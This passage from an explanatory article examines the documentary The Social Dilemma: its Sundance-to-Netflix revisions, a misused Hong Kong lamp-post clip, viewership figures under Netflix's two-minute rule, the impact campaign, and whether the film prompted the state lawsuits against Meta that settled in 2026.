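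The comparison with the platforms is only partly fair. Films commonly use ominous music and frightening stories. Everyone who watches this one also sees the same version, whereas the platforms record how each user reacts and change what they show to keep that person watching.

The filmmakers' editing of one line from Harris is harder to defend. In the film, he says that technology overpowering human weaknesses is "checkmate on humanity". He told OneZero that in his original talk the line followed a passage about deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings made with AI. He suggested that the filmmakers had to compress, and thought the line also fitted a bigger point about control over people's information. But viewers can't tell that the filmmakers moved the line, and Raicu was right to call this misleading.

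## From Sundance to Netflix: revision, release and the size of the audience

*The Social Dilemma* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 26 January 2020. Orlowski said the team had rushed to finish it in time. They went back to the edit that spring, so the version Netflix released in September differed slightly from the one shown at the festival.

### The premiere and the sale

Sundance showed the film in Documentary Premieres, a non-competition section mostly for new work by established directors. In its programme note, which What (Not) to Doc reprints, the festival compared the film to a cross between *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Matrix* and promised testimony from "tech whistle-blowers". In Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski said that some of his interviewees could be called whistleblowers but didn't necessarily see themselves that way. Most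 of the film's insiders explain how familiar products work and what they regret about them, whereas a whistleblower usually reveals something the public doesn't know.

Harvey (2020), who reviewed the film for Variety on 1 February, called it "potent" and one of the most talked-about documentaries at the festival. He thought the acted scenes made a dense subject more accessible, though several critics judged them more harshly in September. He also predicted that many viewers would switch off their devices, "at least temporarily".

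Harvey expected the film to attract buyers around the world, which suggests it was still for sale a week after the premiere. Orlowski told The Moveable Fest that the team made its changes in March and April "while we were closing everything with Netflix". He gave neither a price nor a date for the deal. Orlowski said he and his team already had things they wanted to fix, though the timing means Netflix may have asked for changes.

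### What the makers changed in March and April

The coronavirus pandemic began while they were working. "We need to get this in the movie somehow," Orlowski recalled thinking. The makers haven't listed their other changes. Harvey gives the film's length at Sundance as 93 minutes, and the Netflix version runs for 94, so they probably cut almost as much as they added.

The new passage collects false claims about COVID. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, a reporter says one myth on social media is that drinking water flushes the virus out of the body. Other voices say that nobody is really ill and that 5G radiation is causing the deaths. Harris says that people no longer know what is true, "and now it's a matter of life and death". He calls COVID an extreme version of what social media does to every subject.

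Harris can't have said this during the filming in 2018 and 2019, so the makers must have recorded him again or used a recording from elsewhere.

The pandemic made the argument about misinformation more concrete, because someone who believes a false claim about a disease may be hurt by it. One speaker in the passage says that sources spreading coronavirus misinformation had "something like 52 million engagements", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagements include likes, comments and shares, and people also comment on posts they think are wrong. As worded, the figure also covers everything those sources published, which may include accurate posts.

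### The Hong Kong lamp post

One clip in the film shows a crowd pulling down a lamp post. Some viewers recognised it from a false story about 5G and asked why the makers had used it.

*People cutting down lamp post were not in Wuhan*, a fact check by the Australian news agency AAP, cites photographs and video that place the event in Hong Kong on 24 August 2019, months before the pandemic. The protesters believed the "smart" lamp posts held cameras that could feed facial recognition software. The posts also supported the city's 5G network, but that wasn't why people attacked them.

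The false version appeared the following spring. AFP's *False* (2020), a fact check from 6 April, describes a Facebook post of 29 March which said that Chinese people were destroying 5G towers because they thought the towers caused the virus. More than 28,000 people shared the post. PolitiFact found a similar post from 2 April, which Facebook had flagged as possible misinformation.

In their FAQ for The Social Dilemma, the makers say they deliberately chose the clip as an example of misinformation, to support Harris's line about people "being bombarded with rumors". They don't say when they added it. Harris says the line in the COVID passage, straight after a voice blames 5G for the deaths, and the makers could not have made that passage in time for Sundance in January. They may already have used the footage in the Sundance version for another purpose, since the film also mentions disinformation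 about Hong Kong, but its use beside a 5G rumour must date from the spring revisions.

Their explanation is plausible, but the scene doesn't work as they describe. Nobody speaking in the film explains where the footage came from or that it had a false caption. Harris's next sentence is "People are blowing up actual physical cell phone towers." A viewer who then sees a crowd topple a tall post will naturally take it as footage of such an attack, which is the mistake the Facebook posts encouraged. The makers didn't need the clip to make the point, because people really had set fire to several towers in the United Kingdom, according to PolitiFact.

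The articles the makers link to in the FAQ don't help much either. They concern Chinese accounts that spread disinformation about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, a separate matter from the 5G caption.

### Release before the US election

Netflix released the film in more than 190 countries on 9 September 2020, just under eight weeks before the US presidential election. Two days later Orlowski and Harris appeared together on American public television, in Amanpour and Company's *In the Digital Age, Lies Spread Faster, Truth Will Never Win* (2020). The presenter said Harris made "a cameo appearance" in the film, which greatly understates his role.

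With the election in mind, Orlowski told The Moveable Fest that Facebook had just confirmed that Russian groups were trying to manipulate voters again. He quoted Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, who says in the film that the Russians didn't hack Facebook in 2016, because they could use the tools it had built for ordinary advertisers.

Orlowski didn't say that he or Netflix had picked the date because of the vote. The sale and the revisions lasted into the spring, so a release in the second half of the year was likely anyway. But the timing surely helped the film get noticed, and it may have led some viewers to think it was about the election, although the filmmakers had started work on it in 2017.

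### Does Netflix do the same thing?

Netflix also recommends titles with algorithms that learn from what people watch, so a film attacking such systems could seem out of place there. The filmmakers reply in their FAQ that Netflix has a different business model. Its subscribers pay a monthly fee, so it earns the same from someone who watches ten hours a day as from someone who watches one hour a week. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who appears in the film, has long argued that people should pay for online services with money instead of data.

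This answer is partly right. In 2020 Netflix, unlike Facebook, earned nothing more when someone spent an extra hour on it. But a subscriber who stops watching will probably cancel, so Netflix also has a reason to keep people watching, though a weaker one than Facebook's. In October 2020 it told investors that it was competing for people's time with YouTube and TikTok, among others, and it reported rising viewing per household as good news. The makers' answer became less accurate in 2022, when Netflix began selling a cheaper plan with advertisements.

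The makers' better argument, which they mention only briefly, is that people choose what goes on a streaming service. A stranger can't upload a rumour about 5G to Netflix and have the system recommend it to millions of households overnight. This makes Netflix a much less likely source of the misinformation the film describes, but it doesn't address Harris's original complaint about lost time.

### How many people watched

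Netflix reported in October 2020 that 38 million households had chosen to watch the film in its first 28 days. It ranked the film second among its documentary features, behind *American Murder: The Family Next Door*, which it projected would reach 52 million. Netflix had 195 million paid memberships at the time, so nearly one in five had started the film.

Under the rule Netflix had adopted that January, a household counted if it "chose to watch and did watch for at least 2 minutes", according to TheWrap's *Netflix Changes How Views Are Counted*. Two minutes is about 2 percent of *The Social Dilemma*, so the count could include households that started the film but soon stopped watching.

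Until then, Netflix had counted a view only when someone watched 70 percent of a film or of one episode of a series. For *The Social Dilemma*, that would have meant about 66 minutes. Frankel's *Netflix Cuts Definition of a 'View' Down to 2 Minutes* gives the example of *The Irishman*, a 209-minute film whose threshold fell from 146 minutes to two. Netflix defended the new rule as fairer to long titles and said two minutes was enough to show that the choice was intentional.

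Netflix also said that the new measure gave figures about 35 percent higher on average. Its example was the nature series *Our Planet*, with 45 million households by the new rule and 33 million by the old one. Applying the average to *The Social Dilemma* gives:

38 million ÷ 1.35 ≈ 28 million households

This is an illustration, because Netflix published no such figure for the film. The average covers series as well as films, and finishing most of one episode is easier than finishing most of a 94-minute documentary. The true figure would be lower if more viewers than usual gave up on the film, and higher if fewer did.

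A year later, in November 2021, the Center for Humane Technology gave a much larger figure, saying that more than 100 million people had watched the film in 190 countries and 30 languages. It used the same figure in its account of the film's influence, which runs to 2025, and The Great Simplification's podcast transcript, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), still gives "over 100 million people". A film on a streaming service keeps gaining viewers, so a total that hasn't changed in more than four years is probably an old estimate that people have kept repeating.

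Netflix's figure counts households over four weeks by a published rule, while CHT's counts people over 14 months. CHT doesn't say who made the estimate, how long someone had to watch to be counted, or whether it includes group screenings. A family of four watching together would be one household in Netflix's figure but could be four people in CHT's.

The larger figure is still believable. If each household averaged two viewers, 100 million viewers would mean 50 million households, only 12 million more than Netflix counted in the first four weeks. At 2.6 viewers per household, the first four weeks would account for the whole figure. But these calculations use the two-minute rule, so even if the estimate is right, it may include many people who saw only a small part of the film.

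### Awards and the impact campaign

The film was nominated for seven Primetime Emmy Awards in 2021 and won two, for writing and picture editing. The two awards suit a production whose writers had to keep changing the script to fit the edit. The awards were for craft and don't settle the arguments over the film's accuracy.

The filmmakers had planned an impact campaign before they had a distributor. At Sundance, Orlowski told Science & Film that the campaign would cover how companies make technology, how governments regulate it and how people use it. He thought changing how companies make it would work fastest, and he wanted both US parties to support rules to protect children and elections.

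Much of the campaign consisted of conversations around screenings. Groups that registered an event with the makers received discussion guides, extra clips and permission to show the film. Because of the pandemic, the makers asked groups to meet online or keep their numbers small. Hosts needed a Netflix subscription until 15 October 2021, when the makers released a free 40-minute version. CHT recommended this version to teachers. The guides and other materials were in English only, so people in much of the world could watch the film but had little help from the campaign.

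The makers also repeated Lanier's appeal to people to delete their social media accounts if they could manage without them, and suggested that companies that needed accounts stop paying for advertisements. They admitted that deleting an account wouldn't fix the wider problem, which they thought needed new designs and regulation.

It is hard to tell how much any of this changed. Science & Film's interviewer told Orlowski that the film had made her uncomfortable but hadn't necessarily changed what she did, and she pointed out that even the experts in it still struggled with their phones. CHT's example of influence is a speech about Apple's new privacy features in which the company's chief executive, Tim Cook, said "we cannot allow a social dilemma to become a social catastrophe". The phrase seems to refer to the film, but Apple had announced its main new limit on tracking in June 2020, before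 the film came out on Netflix, so the film can't have prompted that limit.

CHT has since taken a similar approach, combining film and campaigning, to raise concerns about artificial intelligence. Its founders appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by other filmmakers that opened in cinemas on 27 March and later moved to the streaming service Peacock. CHT offers viewers a discussion guide and a list of policies to support.

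### Did the film lead to the lawsuits against Meta?

The Center for Humane Technology's largest claim about the film's influence is that it helped prompt lawsuits against technology companies. The center says that 42 state attorneys general filed a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023 and "directly cited" the film as a catalyst. It adds that the film helped spur a large group of federal cases in which families and school districts accuse Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap of making addictive products.

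The figure of 42 is right, but it covers several lawsuits. The Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (2023) announced that 42 attorneys general had sued in federal and state courts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 33 states in a joint federal case, Florida in a separate federal case, and seven states and the District of Columbia in their local courts.

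The claim that 42 attorneys general cited the film as a reason to sue is unproven. CHT doesn't say which of them cited it, or identify a court filing or public statement in which they did. One of them may well have mentioned the film in a speech or an interview, but that would be much weaker than 42 of them naming it as a reason to sue.

In November 2021, a group of attorneys general announced an investigation that was more likely prompted by leaked Facebook research than by the film. Newspapers had published the internal research in September and October. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied it before she left the company, and some of it concerned Instagram's effects on teenagers. The film had come out more than a year earlier and contained nothing comparable.

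The states' argument at trial depended on this kind of evidence. They told a federal jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. Former employees who explain on camera how a feed works can make such an accusation easier to believe, but proving what a company knew takes its own documents and sworn testimony. The film may have helped by making voters and officials more receptive, though that influence would be very hard to measure.

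CHT's description of the case as ongoing is out of date. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled about a week later. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) reported in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that the agreement covers claims by 47 states and requires new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The judge soon approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. These 29 are probably the states in the federal trial.

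Texas reached a separate agreement. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a November analysis from the think tank AEI, estimates that the two deals could total about $18 billion. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the multistate deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, 2026).

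Meta settled during the trial, agreeing to pay the states and change its products. The jury therefore never decided whether the company had misled the public or whether its designs had harmed children. Critics of the film had raised that question of cause six years earlier.
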